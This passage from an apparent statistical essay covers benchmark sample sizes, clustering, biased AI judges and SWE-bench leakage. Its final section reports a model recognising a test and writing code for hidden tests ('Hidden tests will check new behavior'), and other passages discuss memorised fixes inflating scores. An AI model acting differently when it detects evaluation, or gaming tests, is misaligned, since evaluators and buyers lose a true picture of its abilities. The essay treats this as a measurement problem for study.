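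Kotawala measured that kind of variation for neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten, with the 14 subjects as clusters. The median rho of the difference was only 0.001, but with an average of 859 questions per subject, this nearly doubles the variance. For the models in fourth and fifth place, rho was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, because their gap came mainly from particular subjects. Confirming their 6.6-point gap would take 13,621 questions instead of 432, more than the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro.

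Clustering by subject raised the number of unresolved pairs from four of nine to six. These estimates are rough because there are only 14 subjects, but when Kotawala resampled the subjects, he found five or six unresolved pairs in 99.9% of the samples. For a buyer choosing between the fourth and fifth models, the approximate maximum regret rises from 0.08 to 0.43 points, which is still small.

Whether subjects should count as clusters depends on the target population. A buyer whose work covers the same 14 subjects in the same proportions can treat the mix as fixed, so differences between subjects add no sampling error. A buyer who wants to know about other subjects has to treat the 14 as a sample. They were not drawn at random, and even if they had been, counting them as 14 observations would give a bound of at least 0.16.

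Kotawala also tried other groupings. Random groups left four pairs unresolved, half-subjects left five, and four levels of difficulty left all nine. The objection to the MATH-500 result also applies to the difficulty grouping, since a test designer can hold the mix of difficulty fixed.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two ways of running the model Qwen3.6 as a coding agent on SWE-bench. One resolved 17.2 percentage points more of the tasks, with a 95% interval of 9.6 to 20.1 points when the 11 repositories were resampled. A test that counted only which version did better in each repository was less conclusive, with six wins, no losses and five ties, and an adjusted p-value of 0.06.

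### Thousands of questions from 118 rules

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can recommend the right repair when a monitoring system detects a fault in industrial equipment. It has 6,690 questions, generated from 118 rules that engineers wrote. For the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action, the paper reports an average rho of 0.896 and a design effect of about 40, so these questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones.

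That figure is probably too low. If rho were 0.896, a model would get almost everything right on some rules and almost everything wrong on the rest, but only 7% of models' scores on individual rules were exactly 0 or 100%. The confidence intervals that De Silva and colleagues calculated from rule averages are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample of about 500.

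The difference between the top two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, is less clustered than their scores. They were less than 1 point apart, with a p-value of 0.15 in a test that treated all questions as independent and 0.51 in a test on rule averages. The two test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.6 and 1.3 points, so the design effect for the difference is about 5, and the 5,180 questions give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Choosing the higher scorer therefore has a maximum regret of about 0.2 points under the normal approximation.

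### Clusters that nobody labelled

Many tests do not record which items share a source. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer the clusters from the wording. They use a model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, which are similar for prompts with similar meanings, and then group prompts whose numbers are close. On four sets of security-testing prompts, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

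Similar wording is only a proxy for similar outcomes. The method also assumes that a system has the same chance of success on every prompt in a cluster. Although it finds fewer independent samples, it sometimes gives much narrower intervals than the ordinary calculation. For one set, its interval for a model's success rate ran from 24% to 28%, compared with 22% to 40%. The narrower interval describes the clusters already in the test and leaves out how new clusters might differ from them. A buyer could use the method to find likely clusters and then count each one as a single observation in the regret bound.

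### Repeated runs

Several runs of one system on the same item also form a cluster, so they count as at most 1/rho independent observations. In an example by Miller, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions, which makes rho one third. Any number of runs on one question then counts as at most three single runs on different questions. The limit can be much lower in practice. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by a language model counted as only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

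A tester with a fixed number of runs should therefore use as many different items as possible. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of dividing 400 runs among items when the variance between items is five times the variance between runs. Running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten items 40 times each. Repeating items makes sense once the tester has used every available item.

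Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks that need tools. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o had a rho of 0.30, so its 64 runs on a question gave about as much information as three independent runs. On the easiest questions, GPT-5 had a rho of 0.77, so its 64 runs gave about as much as 1.3. Their formula for the standard error nevertheless divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent. For GPT-5 on the easiest questions, that would make the standard error about seven times too small.

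## MT-Bench: one AI judge marks every answer

The 80 questions in MT-Bench are open-ended, and most have no reference answer for a program to check responses against. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the test, therefore uses a language model as the judge. The judge either scores each answer or picks the better of two.

A shared judge can bias every item in the same direction. If the judge gives longer answers higher marks and system B writes longer answers than system A, B gets a small bonus on every question. For any one judge, the items can still be independent, so the average difference between the systems converges as the tester adds questions, but it converges to the true gap between the systems plus the judge's bias. If the tester counts everything marked by one judge as a single cluster, then R = 1 and the bound of 0.61/√R gives a maximum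 regret of 0.61, worse than the 0.5 of a coin toss.

### Anand's variance model

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much judges differ in the systems they favour. In Anand's model, a system's average score has an error variance of

V = V_si/n_i + V_sj/n_j + V_sij/(n_i·n_j) + V_e/(n_i·n_j·n_r),

where n_i is the number of items, n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of times each judge marks each answer. V_si is large if different systems do well on different items, and V_sj is large if different judges favour different systems. V_sij covers preferences that a judge shows only on particular items, and V_e covers changes of mind when a judge marks the same answer again. A judge who is equally harsh on everyone adds nothing to V, because the harshness cancels when the buyer compares two systems. The difference between two systems has a variance of 2V.

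More items shrink every term except V_sj/n_j. With one judge, that term stays the same whether the test has 80 questions or 80,000.

Anand collected about 350,000 judgments to estimate the terms. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on a scale from 0 to 5, and marked every answer three times. The questions came from MT-Bench and two similar tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Anand also wrote a fourth set of questions, kept those on which systems' scores differed most, and tested the set on a slightly different group of systems.

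Reliability is the share of the variance in systems' average scores that comes from consistent differences between systems. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. With one judge, reliability can't exceed V_s/(V_s + V_sj), where V_s is the variance between systems. The minimum detectable difference, 1.96·√(2V), is the smallest observed difference that is significant at the 5% level. The table gives detectable differences and regret in points on the 0–5 scale, for one judge drawn from the nine.

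| Questions | Reliability ceiling, nine judges | Reliability ceiling, six current judges | Detectable difference, 30 items | Detectable difference, unlimited items | Regret floor (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

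Three of the nine judges were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a copy of another judge reached through a different provider. Anand treats the results from the other six as the main ones, since nobody would use those three as judges in practice. With the six, a single judge can reach a reliability of 0.8 on every set except MT-Bench, where its reliability stays just below 0.8 no matter how many questions it marks. Reaching 0.8 on MT-Bench with 30 questions takes five judges like the six, or 25 like all nine.

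### From judge error to regret

Anand doesn't calculate regret, but a floor for it can be estimated from the paper's figures. Suppose a buyer draws one judge at random and has unlimited items. The only remaining error is the judge's preference for one system over the other, which has a standard deviation of √(2V_sj). If these preferences are roughly normal across judges, maximum regret is about 0.17 times that standard deviation, as in the drug trial. The limiting detectable difference is 1.96 standard deviations. For MT-Bench it is 0.48 points, so the standard deviation is 0.48/1.96 = 0.24 points and the floor is 0.17 × 0.24 = 0.04 points. Anand's limits for the four sets range from 0.40 to 1.09 points, which gives floors of roughly 0.03 to 0.09 points.

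Going from 30 questions to infinitely many lowers maximum regret on MT-Bench only from about 0.055 to 0.04 points. Adding a second judge for the same 30 questions lowers it by about as much. With only the current judges, maximum regret could not fall below about 0.025 points, provided that the spread between systems stays the same.

These losses are small, at most 2% of the scale. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median size of 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale, and all 17 were smaller than the detectable difference. As on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a buyer who took the higher scorer each time would still have lost little on average.

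That reassurance depends on defining the gap as this calculation does, as the average difference that the whole group of judges would report, including any bias they share. Answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public tests, so the judges were probably scoring some wordiness as quality. Anand also compared AI judges with human experts on a set of machine-written summaries. Going from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

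### A judge with a fixed bias

Most buyers don't draw a judge at random. They choose one model and use it throughout. Put scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and let b be the most by which this judge's long-run difference between two systems can misstate the true gap. If the gap D is no larger than b, regret can't exceed b. If D is larger, the average difference has to miss its expected value by at least D − b before the buyer chooses wrongly, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

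regret ≤ D·exp(−N(D − b)²/2), so maximum regret ≤ b + 0.61/√N.

The buyer therefore needs N ≥ 0.368/(epsilon − b)² items. For an epsilon of 0.05, a judge with a bias of up to 0.02 raises the requirement from 148 items to 409. The formula does not apply when epsilon is b or less. If the gap between the systems is exactly b, the judge's bias can cancel the better system's advantage. The buyer then picks the worse system about half the time, so the expected regret is about b/2 at any sample size. If the gap is slightly below b, the bias can make a very large test favor the worse system almost every time, so the worst-case regret approaches b.

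Real biases can be much larger than 2 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested AI judges on MMLU-Pro questions, which have an answer key. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was truly ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 points, but the judge Mistral Large put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 17.3. Its bias was about 17.5 points, and a buyer who relied on it would almost always have chosen Qwen and lost 4.8 points. Another judge, Gemma 4 31B, made nearly the same error, even though it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3 12B. In mathematics the two judges were off by 4 to 5 points, but the true gap was only 0.3, so a buyer who chose the wrong model would have lost only 0.3 points.

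Judges can also favour their own answers. In a medical comparison, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that each of eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model families, and in Anand's data self-preference explained less than 5% of V_sj. A hospital should avoid using either candidate as the judge, but Fiedler's biology result shows that an outside judge can also be badly biased.

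The judge's verdicts alone can't reveal the bias, because if B wins with longer answers, the verdicts are the same whether the judge prefers their content or their length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that when every answer has a fixed style, comparisons carry no information about how much each contributed. In their experiments, collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no such information. A tester can get it by showing the judge a short and a long version of the same content. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate version every time, while the strongest of the 15 judges had little or no such bias.

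### Adding judges

Averaging n randomly drawn judges divides V_sj by n, so four judges would halve the floor for MT-Bench, from 0.04 to 0.02 points. Anand checked this by averaging judges in groups of two and three, and their disagreement fell about as much as the formula predicts.

Averaging several judges removes only the preferences they don't share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6,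 Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

These effective numbers don't convert directly into regret, because they describe errors on single items. If a question misleads every judge, the errors may affect both systems equally and cancel out. Errors do harm when they repeatedly favour the same system, and a panel whose judges all have the same bias b has that bias too.

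### Better rubrics

A better marking scheme can raise reliability at no extra cost per answer. Anand's main figures use a generic 0–5 rubric, but Anand also had judges mark MT-Bench answers under the test's original instructions, which use a 1–10 scale and supply reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On matched data, switching to the original instructions raised the reliability ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 questions from 18 to 3.

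Regret improves less. With both scales converted to 0–5, Anand's figures imply a floor of 0.040 points under the generic rubric and 0.036 under the original one. But the original rubric also spreads the systems further apart, so the floor falls by about a third relative to the typical difference between systems.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some judges favour the first score listed in a rubric and others the last. Averaging over a few random orders of the scores reduced the error for most models.

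### Pairwise comparison in both orders

Judges agree much more about which of two answers is better than about what score an answer deserves. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, although only 11 systems had complete data. The remaining V_sj implies a regret floor of about 0.8 percentage points of win rate, which is small compared with the spread of the systems' win rates, from 10% to 87%.

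In this format, a system won 8.6 points more often on average when the judge saw its answer first, and one system won 25 points more often. If a buyer comparing A with B always shows A first, the average effect would raise A's win rate by about 4.3 points and lower B's by the same amount, which could easily make the worse system win. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of answer pairs, depending on the judge. Running every comparison in both orders balances out the advantage of going first but doubles the judging cost.

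Judging each pair in both orders does not correct a judge's bias toward certain styles. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, a majority vote over both orders recovered the best answers no more often than simple win-counting, because the judge still preferred elaborate ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote losing answers to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts, even when both orders were used, but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. Their judges were older open models, so current ones may do better. Still, the high agreement that Anand found in pairwise judging could partly reflect a shared bias toward certain styles.

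### Correcting the judge with human marks

Suppose the hospital also wants its system to draft replies to patients, and an AI judge marks each draft as acceptable or not. Nurses can mark a random sample of the drafts too. To correct the judge's average difference between A and B, the hospital subtracts the average amount by which the judge's differences exceeded the nurses' in that sample. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this kind of correction is unbiased at any sample size, however biased the judge is.

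The bias b then disappears from the regret calculation, and the uncertainty in the correction takes its place. With N messages marked by the judge alone and m others marked by both the judge and the nurses,

maximum regret ≈ 0.17·√(V_J/N + V_E/m),

where V_J is the variance of the judge's paired difference and V_E is the variance of its error. Suppose the judge separates the two systems on 20% of messages, and its paired difference is off by 1 on 10% of them. With N = 1,000 and m = 100, maximum regret is about 0.6 points. If the nurses also see a difference on 20% of messages, their 100 marks alone would give about 0.8 points, and they would have to mark 167 messages to match the corrected judge.

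Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no better than the systems it marks, no correction can reduce the number of human marks needed by more than half.

An AI judge that agrees well with people can still need correcting. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated a judge that rewards length and used it to compare two versions of a feedback tool. The version with shorter, plainer writing was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge scored that version 0.08 points lower than the other, although its agreement with human marks was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correcting the judge's scores with human marks for 15 items per version put the better version ahead by 1.43 points.

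Arawjo recommends at least 30 human marks per system, on the same randomly chosen items for both, and warns against using those items to adjust the judge's instructions. Human marks for only one system aren't enough. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores in the biology test with error rates measured on only one of them, Mistral Large's error grew, and Qwen appeared to lead by 33 points. With separate human marks for each model, the corrected scores put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

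If the hospital wants a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, it should leave the judge out. An error in the judge's paired difference can range from −2 to 2, twice the range of the nurses' own difference, so the corrected estimate has a bound of 0.61·√(1/N + 4/m). The bound from the nurses' marks alone is 0.61/√m. For an epsilon of 0.05, the nurses would have to mark 148 messages without the judge and at least 589 with it, because the bound must hold even if the judge's marks are worthless.

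## SWE-bench Verified: when the test is not a sample of the work ahead

Even with perfect marking, a score describes only the population that the items came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two estimands, or quantities that a benchmark score might be meant to estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a system's success rate on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is its success rate on all questions similar to them.

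The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3 analyses 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond and two other tests. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for other questions the benchmark could have contained. A buyer usually cares about a third quantity, the success rate on their own future work, which may not resemble the benchmark at all.

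### When the benchmark is the whole target

A leaderboard operator may want to rank two systems only on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If both systems attempt every task, the choice of tasks adds no error. The only remaining error comes from randomness in the systems' responses.

When the tasks are fixed, each repeated run counts as a separate observation. Chance variation in A's result on a task is independent of the variation in B's result and in A's other runs, so the two-arm bound from the drug trial applies. With K runs per task, maximum regret is at most 0.43/√(500K), which is 1.9 points for one run and 0.6 points for ten. This differs from the earlier case, where the target was a wider population of questions and ten answers to one question counted as one item.

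NIST points out that the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. In one example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both of two question sets, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently, so rerunning the table questions would change the score less.

An operator who wants to save money can run N tasks chosen at random from the benchmark's T. This is sampling without replacement, since no task can come up twice. The draws are not independent, because each easy task drawn leaves fewer easy ones behind, but Hoeffding proved that his inequality still holds. Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, restate the reason, which is that the average of any convex function of the sum of the sampled scores is no larger without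 replacement than with it. The exponential in Hoeffding's proof is convex, so the upper bound on its average still applies.

Robert Serfling tightened the inequality in 1974 by replacing N with N/(1 − (N − 1)/T). For paired differences, this gives

maximum regret ≤ 0.61·√((1 − (N − 1)/T)/N).

For an epsilon of 0.05, the operator needs 114 of the 500 tasks instead of 148. For an epsilon of 0.01, 442 tasks are enough, whereas the ordinary bound requires 3,679, more than seven times the size of the benchmark. A small improvement by Bardenet and Maillard, which helps once the sample exceeds half the population, lowers 442 to 441. These figures treat each system's result on each task as fixed, so they leave out response noise, and they don't apply to tasks outside the 500.

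### How 12 repositories became 500 tasks

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of public Python projects. Each task pairs a reported problem with the code as it was before the fix. A system passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests, some of which came with the original fix. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reports 2,294 tasks from 12 repositories. Django, a web framework, supplies 850 and SymPy, a mathematics library, supplies 386, so more than half the tasks come from two projects.

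In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each. The 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested became SWE-bench Verified. The screening improved the marking but removed vague problem reports, which a buyer's programmers may have to deal with every day. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* narrows the selection further, to the 484 tasks Epoch AI has validated on its own infrastructure, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

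No step in this history draws tasks at random from a buyer's future work. If a company's code is private and written in another language, none of its tasks could have entered the benchmark. Treating repositories as clusters, as in the calculations for GSM-Symbolic, corrects the estimate of the score's precision but doesn't change the population of tasks the score describes.

### Why OpenAI gave up the benchmark

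In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions. For one task, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for extra features that the description leaves out.

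The audited tasks were unusually hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed. If neither system can pass them, they shrink the measured gap without changing its sign. But a system that has memorized the original fixes can pass them, and could score up to 16.4 points higher than an equally good system that has not.

OpenAI found signs that this was happening. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that the company considered almost impossible. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could therefore account for the whole rise, though these figures do not prove that it did.

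The company also used GPT-5 to test three models from different developers for memorized content, with up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed some, a second model checked the strongest cases for this. The company published examples but not each model's leakage rate, which a buyer would need to correct a comparison.

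OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less leakage, but it later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human reviewers judged 249 to be broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 tasks (27.4%) are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the total. Some tests are so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

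### What leakage and tuning do to the guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality applies when the tester draws items independently of the systems. If a developer has trained a system on the items, its expected score on them no longer equals its success rate on the target population.

Suppose system B would solve 60% of tasks without memorisation, but has memorised the answers to 20% of the benchmark. Its expected score rises by 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 points. It would rise just as much on a benchmark of 50,000 tasks with the same share of leaked answers. If memorisation raises A's score equally, the errors cancel in the comparison, but a buyer has no reason to expect this when the two developers used different training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes benchmark scores as a mixture of memorised text and real generalisation, and recommends withheld questions with varied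 wording.

Tuning can distort a score even if no answer enters the training data. Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good versions of a system, and any two of them get different results on 10% of tasks. The developer submits the version that scores best on the 500 tasks. That version's score overstates its true success rate by about 1.9 percentage points on average, by the normal approximation.

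If the developer fixed all 20 versions in advance, the logarithmic argument that Manski and Tetenov use for many treatments limits the expected overstatement to √(ln 20/1,000), or 5.5 points. But developers usually adjust each version after seeing the last score. Each score can take 501 values, so the 19 earlier scores could lead to any of 501¹⁹ possible 20th versions, and the limit rises to √(19 × ln 501/1,000), or about 34 points. Real tuning probably overstates the score by much less, but the guaranteed limit is too loose to be useful, even if the 500 tasks began as a random sample of the work.

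Hidden tests solve part of this problem, because developers cannot train on the answers. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But developers who submit repeatedly can still learn something about the test from their scores, and hidden tasks can be just as unlike a buyer's work as public ones.

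### Work that the test never samples

Manski and Tetenov extend their sample-size calculation to trials that leave out part of the target population. Let kappa be the share left out, and suppose that the trial reveals nothing about outcomes there. The worst possibility is that the rejected option succeeds every time in that part while the adopted one always fails. Regret over the whole population is therefore at most

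(1 − kappa) × (regret in the sampled part) + kappa.

To keep this within epsilon, the buyer needs regret of at most (epsilon − kappa)/(1 − kappa) in the sampled part. This bound replaces epsilon in the earlier formulas.

Suppose 3% of the hospital's messages are in languages its nurses cannot read, so the test leaves them out. To keep overall regret within an epsilon of 0.05, the hospital must keep regret on the other 97% within 0.02/0.97, or about 0.021. The Hoeffding bound rises from 74 messages per arm to 433. As kappa, the excluded share, approaches epsilon, the required number grows without limit.

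| Value of kappa or d | Items per arm, separate items, kappa | Shared items, kappa | Shared items, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 148 | 148 |
| 0.01 | 113 | 226 | 230 |
| 0.02 | 197 | 393 | 409 |
| 0.03 | 433 | 866 | 920 |
| 0.04 | 1,696 | 3,391 | 3,679 |
| 0.05 or more | none | none | none |

(The last column uses d, the limit on a different kind of mismatch, which the next calculation introduces.)

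The hospital can often do better than this, because it is extreme to assume that one system fails on every unread message and the other succeeds on all of them. The gap between the systems on the unread messages cannot exceed the share on which they give different answers, and the hospital can measure that share without understanding the messages. If 10% of messages are in other languages, the original formula gives no sufficient sample size. But if the systems disagree on at most 20% of those messages, the unsampled part adds at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to regret. Regret in the sampled part can then be as large as 0.03/0.9, and 332 shared messages are enough.

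This extension helps little with SWE-bench Verified, because a company whose own code could never have entered the benchmark has a kappa of 1.

### When the benchmark gap differs from the real gap

A buyer who believes that the benchmark has some bearing on the work can instead assume that the gap on the benchmark's population, G, and the gap on the buyer's work, D, differ by at most d. They could differ because the tasks are different, because some answers have leaked, or both.

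Take the case where A is better for the work, so D is positive. If G is zero or negative, then D is at most d, and so is the regret. If G is positive, the regret is D times the chance of adopting B, which is at most G times that chance, plus d. The first part is the ordinary regret on the benchmark population, which the sampling bound already limits. In both cases,

maximum regret ≤ 0.61/√N + d.

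This has the same form as the bound for a biased judge, and the two shifts add. If a judge can shift the gap by 2 points and the choice of tasks can shift it by 3, together they use up an epsilon of 5 points and leave no room for sampling error.

The bound gives no sample size when d is at least epsilon, but this does not prove the goal is impossible. Suppose the benchmark gap is zero. On the buyer's work, either A or B may be better by d, and the test results look the same in both cases. A rule that adopts A with probability p loses (1 − p)·d on average if A is better and p·d if B is better. At least one of these losses is d/2 or more, so no rule can guarantee regret below d/2, however many items it uses. A buyer with an epsilon of 0.05 who cannot rule out a mismatch of more than 10 points therefore needs different items, not more of the same kind.

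### Choosing under partial identification

Economists call a quantity partially identified if even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) sets up the problem with an experimental population and a separate target population, and assumes that the experiment measures the first correctly. Yata's *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) credits Stoye with an early solution from 2012.

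Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, consider a government deciding on a policy using trials from other countries. They assume that the policy's effects in any two countries differ by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between the countries' background characteristics. With only one foreign trial, the government has the same problem as the buyer. The trial takes the place of the benchmark, and d is the largest possible difference between the policy's effects in the two countries.

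If d is at most √(π/2) (about 1.25) standard errors of the measured gap, adopting the higher scorer is the minimax-regret rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when d is larger, no rule with a fixed cut-off is optimal. In that case, the best rules divide the work between the two systems when their scores are close.

Suppose two systems disagree on 20% of 500 tasks, so the standard error of the gap between their scores is 2 points. Suppose also that the benchmark gap may differ from the gap on the work ahead by up to 5 points, or 2.5 standard errors. By the normal approximation, maximum regret under the empirical success rule is about 2.8 points. With 8,000 tasks and the same disagreement rate, it would be 4.0 points, and with unlimited tasks it would approach 5. Maximum regret rises with more tasks because, in the worst case, the system that is worse for the work is slightly better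 on the benchmark. With a large test, the rule picks that system almost every time, while with a small one it does so only a little more than half the time.

With about 126 tasks, the mismatch would equal 1.25 standard errors, and adopting the winner would have a maximum regret of 2.5 points, the lowest that any rule can achieve. The buyer can reach the same maximum regret without discarding any of the 500 tasks, by giving the leader a share of the work that rises steadily with its lead. A system that leads by 3 points would get about 80% of the work, and one that leads by 5 would get all of it. The calculation also assumes that the standard error is known. If the systems might disagree much less often than 20% of the time, adopting the winner has a higher maximum regret.

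Infinitely many rules are optimal in this situation, which makes the criterion harder to defend to a manager. One would still give about 4% of the work to a system that trails by 6 points. Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the rule in the example because it divides the work least often. They also prove that every rule is admissible under partial identification, even one that ignores the test, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some.

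A large enough lead can settle the choice even when the test is not a sample of the buyer's work. With 500 tasks and a mismatch of up to 5 points, a lead of more than about 8.3 points gives 95% confidence that the leading system is better for that work. This threshold is the 5 points of mismatch plus 1.645 standard errors.

A buyer with several benchmarks must also decide how much weight to give each. In the policy example, the best weight for a trial falls as its mismatch and sampling error grow. Once even the closest trial has a mismatch above 1.25 standard errors, rules based on that trial alone are optimal. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examines the earlier choice of where to run a trial and finds that picking sites uniformly at random is usually not close to optimal. When one site is the nearest to all the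 places where the policy would apply, the paper's method selects it almost every time. For an AI buyer, this favours a modest test on tasks close to the real work over a large public benchmark.

### Evidence for kappa and d

Kappa is often easy to justify because it only requires counting. The hospital can look up how many messages arrived in each language, or how many had attachments that the test left out, without knowing how well either system handles them.

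Estimating the mismatch d requires evidence about outcomes, because d concerns the systems' performance. The direct way to estimate it is to run both systems on a random sample of the buyer's own work and compare the gap there with the gap on the benchmark. But by Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the gap on that work to within 2 points at 95% confidence takes 18,445 items. Choosing between the systems with items from the same work, at an epsilon of 0.05, takes only 148. A buyer who can draw fresh items from the target population should therefore use them to choose a system rather than to validate the benchmark.

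Fresh replications of old benchmarks cost less to build but provide weaker evidence. A replication uses new items that follow the same recipe as the old ones, so a lower score may mean that the old items had leaked. The variants in GSM-Symbolic are close to a replication, although they reuse the structure of the original problems. In the reanalysis by Długosz and colleagues, most models showed no significant change on these variants. A choice between two systems depends on the gap between their scores, which changes by 2 points if A drops by 5 and B by 3, but stays the same if both drop by 5.

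A replication can therefore show that d is at least a certain size, but a stable gap does not prove that d is small. New Django tasks would reveal memorised Django fixes, but not how the systems perform on a bank's payment software. The next pair of systems may also have different training data from the pair in the replication.

A buyer's own records can provide a better limit. Suppose a company has compared 20 pairs of systems and later found that the gap on the benchmark was always within 2 points of the gap on its own work. If the next pair is no different in kind from the earlier ones, the chance that its error is the largest of the 21 is 1/21, or just under 5%. The company could then use 2 points as a value of d that will probably hold. This reasoning fails if a new generation of systems has trained on the benchmark, or if the work changes in response to the choice, as it does when attackers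 look for weaknesses in whichever system the company adopts.

### Systems that recognise a test

A random sample of the buyer's own work can still mislead if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on a Django task, which OpenAI published in 2026, contains an example. The model recalled that a later version of Django had a parameter called edit_only, decided to add it, and wrote: "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The task description did not explicitly ask for the parameter, but the hidden tests required it. OpenAI presents this as evidence of leakage, and we can't estimate from one case how often it happens. It does show a model writing code with the expected tests in mind, which a user without hidden tests would have no reason to want.

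Any difference in how much the two systems gain from recognising a test also contributes to d. If system B recognises 30% of the items as test items, and its success rate on those is 10 points higher than it would be on the same items in ordinary use, its score is 3 points too high. If A's score is also 3 points too high, the difference between their scores is unaffected. Rewording the items or adding more doesn't remove the error if the new items still look like a test.

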